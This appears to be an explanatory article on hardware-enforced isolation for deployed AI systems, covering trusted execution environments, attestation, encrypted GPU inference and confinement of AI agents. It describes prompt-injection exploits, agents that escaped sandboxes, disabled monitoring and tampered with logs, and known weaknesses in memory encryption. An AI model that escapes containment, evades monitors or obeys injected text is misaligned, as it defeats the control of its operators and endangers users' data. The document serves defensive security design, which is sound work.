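# Hardware-enforced separation between the parts of a deployed AI system

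## What does it mean for hardware to separate the parts of an AI system?

Hardware separates the parts of a deployed AI system when the chips stop one part from reading, altering or commanding another, even if much of the software on those chips is faulty or malicious. These parts include the weights, the planner and the actuators. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The planner, usually a language model and the program that runs it, decides on the next step. An actuator is anything that carries out the planner's decision, such as a software tool, a network request or a robot arm.

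The best-developed mechanism for this is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or alter. Running work inside TEEs is called confidential computing, and it is already sold commercially. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations had it in production and another 57% were testing it. Other mechanisms include separate processors that guard a server's traffic, limits on the links between machines, and functions inside AI chips that restrict how people use the chips.

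### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find out why a test fails. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the programmer's message with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form the prompt, which it sends to a server that runs the model. The server converts the prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model generates new tokens, and the server converts those back into text.

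That text is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the programmer sees a reply. By then the agent may have rewritten much of the project, and Bolin points out that these edits are often the main output, more so than the final message.

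Inside the server, GPUs usually do most of the arithmetic, while ordinary processors (CPUs) distribute requests among the GPUs, copy data in and out of GPU memory, and manage the model's access to databases and devices (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, *Guillotine*, 2025). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the GPUs need the weights unencrypted, because matrix multiplications operate on the actual values of weights and inputs, and techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from such techniques at a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. The machine therefore holds a usable copy of the weights whenever the model is running, and any protection has to surround that copy.

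Following the request from start to finish, a designer could place a boundary at any of these points:

- where the prompt enters the service, so that only the program running the model can read it
- around the GPUs and the CPU memory that feeds them, where the weights lie in plain form (for a large model this includes the links between GPUs)
- between the model and the harness, which turns the model's text into actions
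- between the harness and the tools, so that code the model wrote cannot reach the harness's passwords or logs
- between the tools and everything beyond them: storage, the internet, other companies' services, machinery

The tool's result then travels back across the same boundaries and becomes part of the next prompt, so a web page or file that the agent opens can influence what the agent does next.

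Working products enforce only some of these separations. The sandbox in Codex, the restricted environment in which commands run, covers only the agent's own command-line tool. Tools that users plug in from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company added a separation after starting with none. Its hosted agents at first ran in one container, a walled-off group of programs, so code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials for outside services. An attacker then needed only a prompt injection, hostile text that the model follows as an instruction, to make the model read out those credentials.

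Anthropic's engineers separated the "brain" (model and harness) from the "hands" (sandboxes and tools) and put most credentials in a vault that the sandboxes cannot reach. They had considered issuing weaker credentials instead, but that would have relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. The separation also cut the median wait for the first token by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use.

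### What a boundary rests on

Containers, like most boundaries inside a computer, are software, and their strength depends on the layers underneath. Four of those layers come up constantly:

- A process is a running program with its own share of memory.
- An operating system, and in particular its core, the kernel, divides the machine among processes and keeps them out of each other's memory.
- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with an operating system of its own.
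- A hypervisor is the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and divides the hardware among them.

The hypervisor and the operating system of the physical machine together make up the host, and the virtual machines are its guests.

Each layer can control whatever runs on top of it. A kernel can read the memory of any ordinary process, and a hypervisor can read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine. As the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, writes, "Security is only as strong as the layers below it". In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, one kernel module keeps processes apart, and an attacker who can load a second module can switch the first one off. The usual defences of an AI agent have the same weakness. Even if a prompt filter or a permission rule works perfectly, someone who controls the hypervisor can still read the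 weights and the user's conversation from memory, as Forough and colleagues point out.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole host. Moving the boundary down a layer helps. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own small kernel. An agent inside one has to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine before it can touch the host. The paper avoids a general ranking of sandboxes, because a good design with a bad implementation is still insecure. That caution looks right, since *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents exploited bugs and misconfigurations to escape both containers and virtual machines.

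The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists what this includes in an ordinary cloud: the hardware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the guest's operating system and the application's own software. A bug in any privileged part can break the boundary. Confidential computing aims to reduce the base to the chip, its firmware and whatever runs inside the TEE, which in principle excludes the cloud company's software. In practice, ANSSI warns, cloud companies often insert their own code into the protected virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it up, and customers usually cannot inspect that code. Customers also cannot avoid relying on the chip's manufacturer.

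### Four adversaries

How much any of this is worth depends on where the attacker starts.

An outside intruder controls nothing on the machine and can only send things to it, but that can be enough to steal data. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

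A cloud operator or insider starts from a much stronger position, with control of the hypervisor, the storage and the network. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* stresses that this matters even to customers who don't suspect the operator of malice. Host software is large and has many places to attack, so it is useful not to depend on it. An intruder who has broken into the host also has the same powers as a malicious administrator. People with physical access to the machine are harder to defend against. ANSSI notes that chip vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise, and it advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their cloud company to choose a different company or run their own hardware.

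An attacker may be another tenant, who rents space on the same physical machine. This attacker should not be able to access a neighbour's memory directly, so they look for leftover data or for side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. In the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, data left in shared GPU memory let one tenant reconstruct another's conversation with a language model. ANSSI thinks ordinary virtual machines should be adequate against other tenants and recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer.

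The last adversary is the AI workload itself. Mickens and colleagues build their whole threat model around this adversary, a deployed model whose outputs can reach networks, storage, other chips and industrial equipment. In 2025 they conceded that their discussion of the most dangerous systems was speculative. A year later, Abdollahi and colleagues could cite an OpenAI report describing several real cases of agents escaping their sandboxes during training, along with audits which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

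| Adversary | What it controls at the start | Boundary it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Text and files that the agent will read | The entrance to the service, then the line between planner and tools |
| Cloud operator or insider | Hypervisor, storage, network | The line around the weights and prompts in memory |
| Another tenant | A virtual machine on the same hardware | The line between virtual machines, including caches and GPU memory they share |
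| The AI workload | The planner, and code running in the sandbox | The line between planner and tools, and the line between tools and the outside world |

These categories overlap when a prompt injection succeeds. The outside intruder in effect becomes the AI workload, because the agent acts on the intruder's text with its own permissions. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore don't distinguish between an agent that was hostile from the start and one that was hijacked later, a difference that matters little for containment.

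### Keeping the host out and keeping the workload in

TEEs address the threat from the operator and, to a lesser extent, from other tenants. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists the parties that a TEE could shut out: other applications, the host's operating system and hypervisor, administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. All of these are outside the TEE. The workload inside is not on the list because, in the original use case, it belongs to the customer, who trusts it.

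Confining an agent is the opposite problem, and a TEE can be badly suited to it. Intel's SGX, a TEE from 2015, protects part of a single program, called the enclave. *Domain Page-Table Isolation* (2021) points out that SGX's threat model assumes all the surrounding software is malicious but never considers that the enclave might be. The hardware keeps the surrounding program out of the enclave's memory but lets the enclave access all of that program's memory. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) adds that an enclave can also jump to any point in the surrounding program's code when it exits. If the enclave's code arrives encrypted, nobody outside can vet it beforehand, which makes the enclave a good place to hide malware.

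Newer TEEs are mostly confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual machine as one unit. They do not run inside another program's memory, so the SGX problem does not directly apply to them. But the host still cannot see what the workload is doing.

A workload must be opaque to keep the host out, but someone trying to contain the workload would much rather be able to see inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list, among the defining properties of a TEE, that breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features are off, so that nobody can monitor or alter the program as it runs. The Guillotine design, which is a proposal on paper, requires those features. Mickens and colleagues would run the model on one set of processor cores and its supervisor on another, with no wiring that would let the model reach the supervisor's memory. The supervisor's cores could pause the model, read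 and change its memory, set watchpoints on its code and cut its power.

In both cases, the host of a confidential virtual machine keeps full control over the machine's processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can withdraw them at any moment, as Reshetova and Bilbao explain. A customer who depends on the service may see this as a gap in the protection. But it is useful to an operator whose agent misbehaves, because the operator can still cut the agent's connection or shut it down even though its memory is hidden.

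A TEE also does not affect whether the workload behaves well. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it loaded on what kind of chip, can confirm that a particular model is running, but not that the model's goals are good. Forough and colleagues state that a TEE will faithfully execute a badly specified or misaligned agent. A TEE does not stop an agent from sending secrets out through its own tool calls either.

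Some recent designs aim to protect code from the host while also confining that code. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) runs untrusted code in a WebAssembly-based software sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine uses hardware to keep the host out, while the sandbox confines the code in software. The Airlock design gives the agent and its supervisor separate confidential virtual machines, so hardware also separates them from each other.

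Confining a workload changes what belongs in the trusted computing base, because the component that controls what leaves must work correctly. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which assumes a hostile cloud operator, the trusted computing base consists of the confidential computing hardware and a runtime system that mediates all the agents' external actions. It excludes the agents, models and prompts. Airlock's trusted computing base contains the supervisor's entire virtual machine, including the kernel. Guillotine's contains a misbehaviour detector, which the paper treats as a black box. That detector may be the hardest component of all to get right, and better isolation hardware would not supply it.

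The weights need protection from both the host and the program that uses them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the program inside the TEE has to be able to decrypt the weights to run the model, but must never send them out through the channel it uses for answers. The hardware can stop the host from reading the weights in memory. To guard against the program leaking them, the model's owner has to audit its source code and check that the program actually running matches that code.

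## How does a trusted execution environment work?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses three mechanisms: encrypted memory, hardware checks on which software may access each page of that memory, and attestation. Four designs dominate the market and the research. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA each protect a whole virtual machine.

### Encrypted memory

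A processor has to work on unencrypted data, so encryption happens as data leaves the chip. Intel (2026) describes an encryption engine between the processor's caches, which hold unencrypted data, and the memory chips. The wires outside the processor therefore carry only encrypted data.

Each confidential virtual machine has its own key. On Intel's chips, the upper bits of a memory address carry the number of the key to use, and only Intel's TDX software can use the numbers that belong to confidential virtual machines. According to AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020), a hardware random number generator on AMD's chips produces the key, and dedicated registers hold it where software cannot access it.

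The usual cipher is AES, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time. Used naively, AES would turn every block of zeros in memory into the same ciphertext, and anyone looking at the memory could see the pattern. The mode that Intel uses, AES-XTS, avoids this by mixing in a "tweak", a value that depends on where the block is stored. Let P be the 16 bytes of data, a their physical address, and K1 and K2 two secret keys. Leaving out a detail about neighbouring blocks, the chip computes

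T = AES(K2, a)

C = AES(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T is the tweak, C is the ciphertext and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The same data at two addresses now gives two different ciphertexts. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, because it contains no counter and no fresh random number. The same data at the same address therefore gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same.

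If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer in one block and fills the rest of the block with zeros, someone watching the memory wires sees only two ciphertexts there. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key. Intel acknowledges that its encryption keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who pulls the memory out of a machine. An attacker who keeps watching can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings for each 16-byte block. Software can defend itself by mixing new random values into the data on every write, which takes extra storage. Mixing them in only once makes the dictionary longer but doesn't prevent the attack.

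Physical attacks published in 2025 exploited the repetition in encrypted memory. Hardware could prevent this repetition by using an encryption tweak that changes on every write. SGX on Intel's consumer chips had such a tweak, but Intel discontinued that version partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

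### Checks on who may touch a page

Encryption hides data but does not prevent overwriting. A hypervisor without the key could still corrupt a virtual machine's memory, or save ciphertext and put it back later (a replay attack), which might restore a permission the owner had since revoked. AMD's first two versions of this technology, from 2016 and 2017, did not prevent these attacks because AMD assumed the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable". AMD dropped that assumption in SEV-SNP, and its rule is now that if a virtual machine can read a private page, it must read the value it last wrote there.

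SEV-SNP enforces the rule with a table that has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page available to virtual machines. The entry records the page's owner, which can be the hypervisor, one particular virtual machine or AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. When software tries to write to a page, the main processor translates the address and then looks up the page's entry. If the page has a different owner, the main processor blocks the write. The entry also records the address the owner uses for the page, so the hypervisor cannot swap two pages undetected.

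The hypervisor could still assign a second page to the same virtual machine at the same address and switch between the two, so that the machine would find only some of the data it had written. To prevent this, each entry contains a mark that only the virtual machine can set. New pages start without the mark, and the virtual machine should mark each of its addresses only once, for example when it starts up. If the hypervisor later substitutes a different page, the processor finds no mark and raises an exception, and the virtual machine can shut itself down.

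TDX tracks ownership in smaller units, with one bit for every 64-byte cache line. A host that tries to read a protected line gets a fixed pattern instead of the contents. The host can still overwrite the line, but this flips the bit, so the virtual machine's next read produces an error instead of returning the attacker's data. Some Intel chips can also store a short cryptographic checksum with each line. This catches many physical alterations but not replay, because an attacker who restores an old line also restores its matching checksum.

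SEV-SNP's table restricts writing by the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can still read the ciphertext. SGX and TDX block software from reading the ciphertext as well. Wilke's dissertation on TEE attacks shows that, because SEV-SNP's ciphertext repeats, monitoring it for changes leaks information about the data.

*Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes how Arm's CCA divides the machine into four "worlds": one for ordinary software, including the host; one for the platform maker's services; one for confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms; and one for a small program called the monitor. A table assigns each page of memory to a world, and only the monitor can edit it. The hardware checks this table on every memory access, including accesses by devices such as network cards. Pages can move between worlds while the machine is running, and the system wipes a realm's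 pages before returning them to the host. A second piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, controls the page tables that prevent one realm from accessing another's memory.

AMD's, Intel's and Arm's designs each put a small trusted program above or beside the hypervisor to check what the hypervisor does. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) explains that this program runs on the security processor in AMD's design and on the main processor in Intel's and Arm's. The paper adds that a program simpler than a hypervisor is not necessarily correct. When the paper was written, only AMD's design was in production, and it had already had serious vulnerabilities.

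Data that the virtual machine sends out goes into pages it marks as shared, which the host can read, so the software inside has to encrypt the data first, for example with HTTPS. Newer chips let a virtual machine bring a device inside its boundary after checking the device's attestation. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reports a November 2026 demonstration with networking hardware at up to 400 gigabits per second, and the same approach can extend to GPUs.

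### Four designs compared

| Design | What it encloses | Trusted computing base, besides the processor | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | The enclave's code and Intel's attestation software | Server chips; customers can rent it on Azure |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's TDX module, its loaders and attestation software, plus everything in the virtual machine | Azure and Google Cloud |
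| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The security processor's firmware, plus everything in the virtual machine | Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The monitor and Realm Management Monitor, plus everything in the virtual machine | Early hardware, emulators and development boards |

SGX has the narrowest boundary of the four, as Forough and colleagues note, but a developer has to decide which part of the program goes inside the enclave. TDX and SEV-SNP can run an existing service largely unchanged, but the boundary then includes a complete operating system. TDX also depends on SGX. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists Intel's SGX attestation enclaves among the things a TDX customer has to trust.

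Developers can draw a smaller boundary inside a confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP already lets a virtual machine divide its memory into four privilege levels, so that a small security program at the top level can restrict the operating system below it. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (November 2026) announces plans for products that would let customers move one sensitive component, such as the program that hands out an AI agent's credentials, into its own small confidential virtual machine. Microsoft has not shipped these products yet.

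*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes TDX and SEV-SNP as the two mature designs for whole virtual machines. Both are ordinary commercial products. In February, Microsoft made TDX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon chips available to Azure customers for production use, as Simran Parkhe (2026) announced on the company's blog. Microsoft also offers SEV-SNP on AMD's fourth-generation EPYC chips.

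CCA is further behind. Microsoft designed a server chip, Cobalt 200, that implements it, and opened an early preview of virtual machines on the chip in June (Microsoft, 2026). But Sakurai, who tested on an emulator, reported in September that no production CCA hardware was available. Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board to estimate how fast their Airlock design would run on real CCA hardware.

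### Releasing a model's key, step by step

Suppose a company wants to run its model in a confidential virtual machine that it rents from a cloud provider. The weights are on the provider's disks in encrypted form, and the decryption key is in a key service that the company controls. The company can't inspect the machine in person, and the host could lie about anything it reports. With SEV-SNP, the exchange could go like this:

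1. **Measurement.** The virtual machine starts from an unencrypted image that contains the startup code and the program that will run the model, but no secrets. As the hypervisor loads the image, AMD's security processor computes a hash of the pages, their positions and their types. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. This fingerprint is the measurement, and the company has worked out in advance what it should be from its own copy of the image.
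2. **Signature.** The company sends the virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. It then asks the security processor for a report. The report contains the measurement, information about the system and its security features, and a block of data that the virtual machine supplies, here a hash of the public key and the random number. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware's version numbers. Old firmware cannot produce the signing key of a newer version.
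3. **Certificate chain.** The company now needs to know whose key made the signature. AMD issues a certificate for the key of each chip, and a series of further signatures links that certificate to AMD's root certificate, which the company already has. If every link is valid, the report came from a genuine AMD chip with known firmware.
4. **Freshness check.** The host might be presenting an old report that it recorded earlier. The company hashes the random number that it just sent together with the public key that it received, and checks that the result matches the report.
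5. **Key release.** The company compares the measurement with the value it expected and checks the firmware version against its policy. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over. The host carries the message but cannot open it. The virtual machine opens it with its private key, decrypts the weights and starts serving.

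A dishonest host has few ways around this. If the host changes the program to copy the weights to another machine, the measurement changes, and Microsoft's version of the exchange, for example, does not release the key. If the host replaces the public key with its own, the hash in the report no longer matches. It also cannot simulate the whole chip in software, because it has no signing key that AMD has certified.

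TDX and CCA use different names and formats but work the same way. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX customers also rely on an online Intel service for certificates and lists of revoked certificates. The key service can reduce reliability too, because a virtual machine that restarts during an outage may be unable to fetch its key. Microsoft is previewing a feature that lets confidential virtual machines on TDX restore their encrypted state locally when this happens.

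### What attestation does not show

The report in this example shows what code the machine loaded at startup, what kind of chip it ran on and what firmware it used. If that code has a bug, its measurement is still valid.

The measurement also describes the program only as it was first loaded. A random number proves that the report is recent, but if an attacker breaks into the program an hour after startup, a new report will show the same launch measurement. CCA provides extra measurements that software can extend while the virtual machine runs, but they help only if uncompromised software records the right events. Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation proves neither that an agent is honest nor that the measured software remains uncompromised. For instance, a prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its program.

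The measurement can also leave out the weights. In the example, the weights arrive after startup, so the measurement covers the program that loads them but not the weights. An owner who wants proof of which model is running could put a hash of the weights in the image and have the program check the weights against it before loading them.

Someone also has to decide which measurements to trust, and that is harder than checking a signature. Forough and colleagues stress that attestation is only as useful as the customer's ability to interpret it. Customers can review the source code Intel publishes for its TDX module, but they have to trust that the version Intel signed matches that code.

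### What the makers exclude

The chip makers list attacks that their designs do not cover:

- **Denial of service.** The host keeps its power to starve or stop a guest. AMD even guarantees the hypervisor that it can always regain control of the processor, and does not guarantee the guest any minimum running time.
- **Attacks on memory while the machine is running.** SEV-SNP can protect against someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, but AMD excludes attacks on the memory wires of a live machine. Intel's own table lists confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial" and protection against physical replay as "no". Protection against physical alteration is also "no", or "partial" on chips with the checksum enabled.
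- **Faults and power measurements.** The TDX threat model excludes attackers who disturb the chip to cause errors, or who learn secrets from its power use, as Cheng and colleagues report.
- **Many side channels.** AMD does not specifically prevent attacks that watch how a program uses shared parts of the processor, and it asks programmers to write sensitive code so that it leaks less. It also offers no protection against an attacker who works out which program is running from its memory access patterns.
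- **Flaws inside the boundary.** Code in the virtual machine has to protect itself against bad input, including input that the host supplies. It also has to encrypt whatever it stores on disk, since the hardware protects data only while in use.

The side-channel exclusion is hard to remove because the hypervisor and its guests share a machine. The hypervisor schedules the processor, can interrupt a guest at any time and sees some of the guest's memory events. Zhou and colleagues argue that modern processor cores have become too complex for anyone to reason reliably about isolation inside them. They propose giving each guest its own cores, which removes leaks within a core but not every leak between cores.

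AMD applies its exclusion of physical attacks strictly. Researchers reported that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise SEV-SNP guests by making two addresses refer to the same memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no mitigation, because the attack is outside the published threat model. In 2020 AMD had described attacks on live memory as very complex and requiring a lot of resources. That justification is weaker now, since Sakurai describes two such attacks from 2025 as practical.

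This matters for the key-release example because the report doesn't include the machine's location. An attacker could present a genuine AMD chip on their own workbench, pass all five steps and attack the memory hardware once the key arrives. Sakurai proposes that a data centre's operator sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The customer would then check that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches one on a certificate. In tests, this check took about 5 milliseconds on both TDX and SGX.

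AMD and Intel have related schemes. AMD can issue a signing key tied to a particular cloud company, which is the kind of customer it mainly intends this for. Intel lets owners endorse their own SGX and TDX machines. All these schemes depend on the organisation guarding its buildings and supply chain. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes an attacker with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so a cloud company's certificate doesn't protect a customer from the company itself.

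## Can model weights stay sealed while GPUs use them?

Model weights can stay encrypted on the way to a GPU, but they must be decrypted before the GPU can compute with them. Sealing the weights during use therefore means preventing anyone else from accessing them wherever they are unencrypted. Nvidia has offered this protection since its Hopper generation of GPUs, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes Nvidia's GPU trusted execution environment (TEE) as the only one then reaching the market on a large scale.

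The GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machines described in the last section. The host assigns the GPU to one of these machines, and the Nvidia driver inside it sets up the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

### From storage to GPU memory

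On an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, the weights pass through these places when a company loads its model:

| Where the weights are | Their form there | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage and the host's disks | Encrypted | A key held in a key service |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Plain to the software inside, encrypted on the memory chips | The CPU's TEE |
| Staging buffer and the PCIe link to the GPU | Encrypted | Session keys that the driver and the GPU share |
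| GPU memory and arithmetic units | Plain | A firewall on the GPU, and the chip's packaging |

The owner typically encrypts the weights with one key and encrypts that key with a second one, which stays in a key service. The owner can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. The file is still worth guarding because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, a thief could keep a copy until someone breaks the cipher or gets into the key service.

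The key service can run in three places. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could rewrite the access policy and decrypt the weights, and so could the cloud company itself. An owner that runs its own service avoids these risks, but has to build it securely and validate attestation reports correctly, which are both hard. If the service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves protected memory, but some TEEs have no permanent storage to keep it in.

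RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two should withstand thieves as capable as state-backed groups. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these two levels effectively require a key service inside the TEE. RAND also asks for TEEs that resist physical attacks, but AMD and Intel exclude most such attacks from their security guarantees.

Releasing the key takes one more check than in the CPU example because the GPU must be verified too. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the virtual machine sends the GPU's evidence along with its own, and the service that checks the evidence can ask Nvidia to verify the GPU's part. The key service releases the key only if both parts pass. An attacker who could forge the GPU's evidence would defeat this check, which the later section on broken protections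 discusses.

The GPU's report contains 64 records with hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration. Nvidia also supplies the values that these hashes should match, so a match means that the GPU runs firmware that Nvidia approved. Customers cannot inspect most of that firmware, because Nvidia does not publish it. Nvidia (2025) states in its release notes that a GPU in its mode for developers' tools fails attestation.

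The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the weights must be encrypted again before they are sent to the GPU. The driver software encrypts them with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can read. One of the GPU's copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out, fetches the ciphertext, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. The driver and the GPU each keep a counter that goes up with every transfer, so the GPU rejects old ciphertext if the host replays it. CPU memory encryption has no such counter, as the last section explained.

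Once the weights are in the protected region, the firewall blocks the host from reading them. The GPU confines its compute engines to the region while they work there, and the copy engines encrypt whatever leaves it. Before the host can access the GPU's memory again, the chip deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack, and Gu and colleagues think an attempt would probably destroy the chip. The virtual machine's memory may be an easier target for a thief with physical access, since it holds the same weights and its wires run across the motherboard.

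### Accelerators with and without their own protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for bringing an accelerator (a GPU or other AI chip) inside the boundary. One uses an accelerator that has its own TEE, with encryption, attestation and disabled debugging. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the key. The CPU passes along ciphertext that it cannot read, so the software on the CPU doesn't need a TEE.

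In a looser version, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The H100 works this way, so the weights are also unencrypted inside the virtual machine. In both versions, a flaw in the accelerator could expose the weights if it lets the CPU read protected memory or turn debugging back on. In the looser version, flaws in the virtual machine's operating system or any other software running there could also expose them.

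The other design is for accelerators without a TEE. It "bridges" the CPU's enclave to the accelerator, making the accelerator an extension of the enclave. For example, the hardware could let only the enclave's processor cores reach the accelerator. Alternatively, the TEE could be the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, but it would then again include a full operating system.

The weights cross the bridge unencrypted, so someone who taps the link could copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight" and say it needs further protections on the accelerator, including memory encryption and disabled debugging. A bridge might be good enough for a company that worries about the host's software but guards the building where the hardware sits. It looks like a poor choice for weights on somebody else's premises.

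Neither design protects the weights from the program that loads them, so it matters who compiles that program from its audited source code. If the cloud company compiles it, the model's owner cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks the weights. If the owner compiles it, the cloud company and the users have the same worry about their data. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source code separately and checks that the results are identical.

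An attacker could also run a retired version of the program that has a known flaw and let it fetch the key, so the owner has to revoke each version's access when retiring it.

### An outside look at the H100

Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver, but the GPU's firmware is largely closed, as is much of CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on the GPU. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, inferred what they could about the closed parts. They recorded the traffic between the open driver and the chip, swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed software, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

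Researchers tested the firewall by trying to read the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings, from the host. An administrator on the host can ordinarily read and change these registers. The researchers' program tried to read every four-byte slot in the 16-megabyte range through which the host reaches them, about 4.2 million slots. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%, and almost all the others returned zero. The firewall clearly filters these reads, but no one has publicly explained what the remaining 1,042 slots do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to do so.

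They also traced six paths by which data move between the virtual machine and the GPU. Encryption covered most commands and bulk transfers, but the researchers found several gaps:

- The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's management processor, but not the pointers that track their place in the queue. A malicious host could follow the activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
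- Large transfers to that processor take longer than small ones, so their timing may reveal their size.
- The driver signs its instructions to wipe memory but does not encrypt them, so the host can read them but not change them. The signal that reports completion has no protection at all.

These gaps could let a host infer what the GPU is doing and in some cases interfere with it, but none of them revealed the weights. However, the weights travel by CUDA's own path, the only one the researchers could not assess. They saw CUDA's driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, which fits the design described above, but they label the rest of their account "reasoned speculation". The claim that weights are encrypted on their way to the GPU therefore rests on Nvidia's description and indirect evidence.

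### From one GPU to a rack

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Each H100 in Gu and colleagues' test machine had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least 13 such GPUs, and protection that covers only one GPU is not enough.

Hopper's full confidential mode gives each virtual machine one GPU. Another mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed interconnect. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left out this encryption for performance reasons. Much of the NVLink traffic consists of intermediate results, so leaving it unencrypted puts users' prompts at risk as well as the weights.

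*Confidential LLM Inference* notes that software could avoid NVLink by encrypting everything and sending it through the host. That route has far less capacity. Each Rubin GPU's NVLink connection carries 3,600 gigabytes per second, about 14 times the 256 its PCIe connection carries, according to a technical overview of the platform republished by Nvidia's partner WWT.

Nvidia planned to add NVLink encryption with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In August 2025 it still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, according to its release notes, which described the limit as temporary. It is unclear how much of Blackwell's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100 encrypts its built-in memory, but Nvidia's notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips.

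Blackwell should also remove the need for a staging buffer. The GPU would read the virtual machine's private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted PCIe link, so software would no longer need to do a second round of encryption, and there would be less that programmers could fail to protect. The CPU, the GPU and the operating system must all support this. Linux added its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's 590 driver still used the staging buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell.

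Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in early 2026, extends the boundary to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one protected environment covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 20 terabytes, so a model with several trillion weights would fit inside one boundary. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including NVLink.

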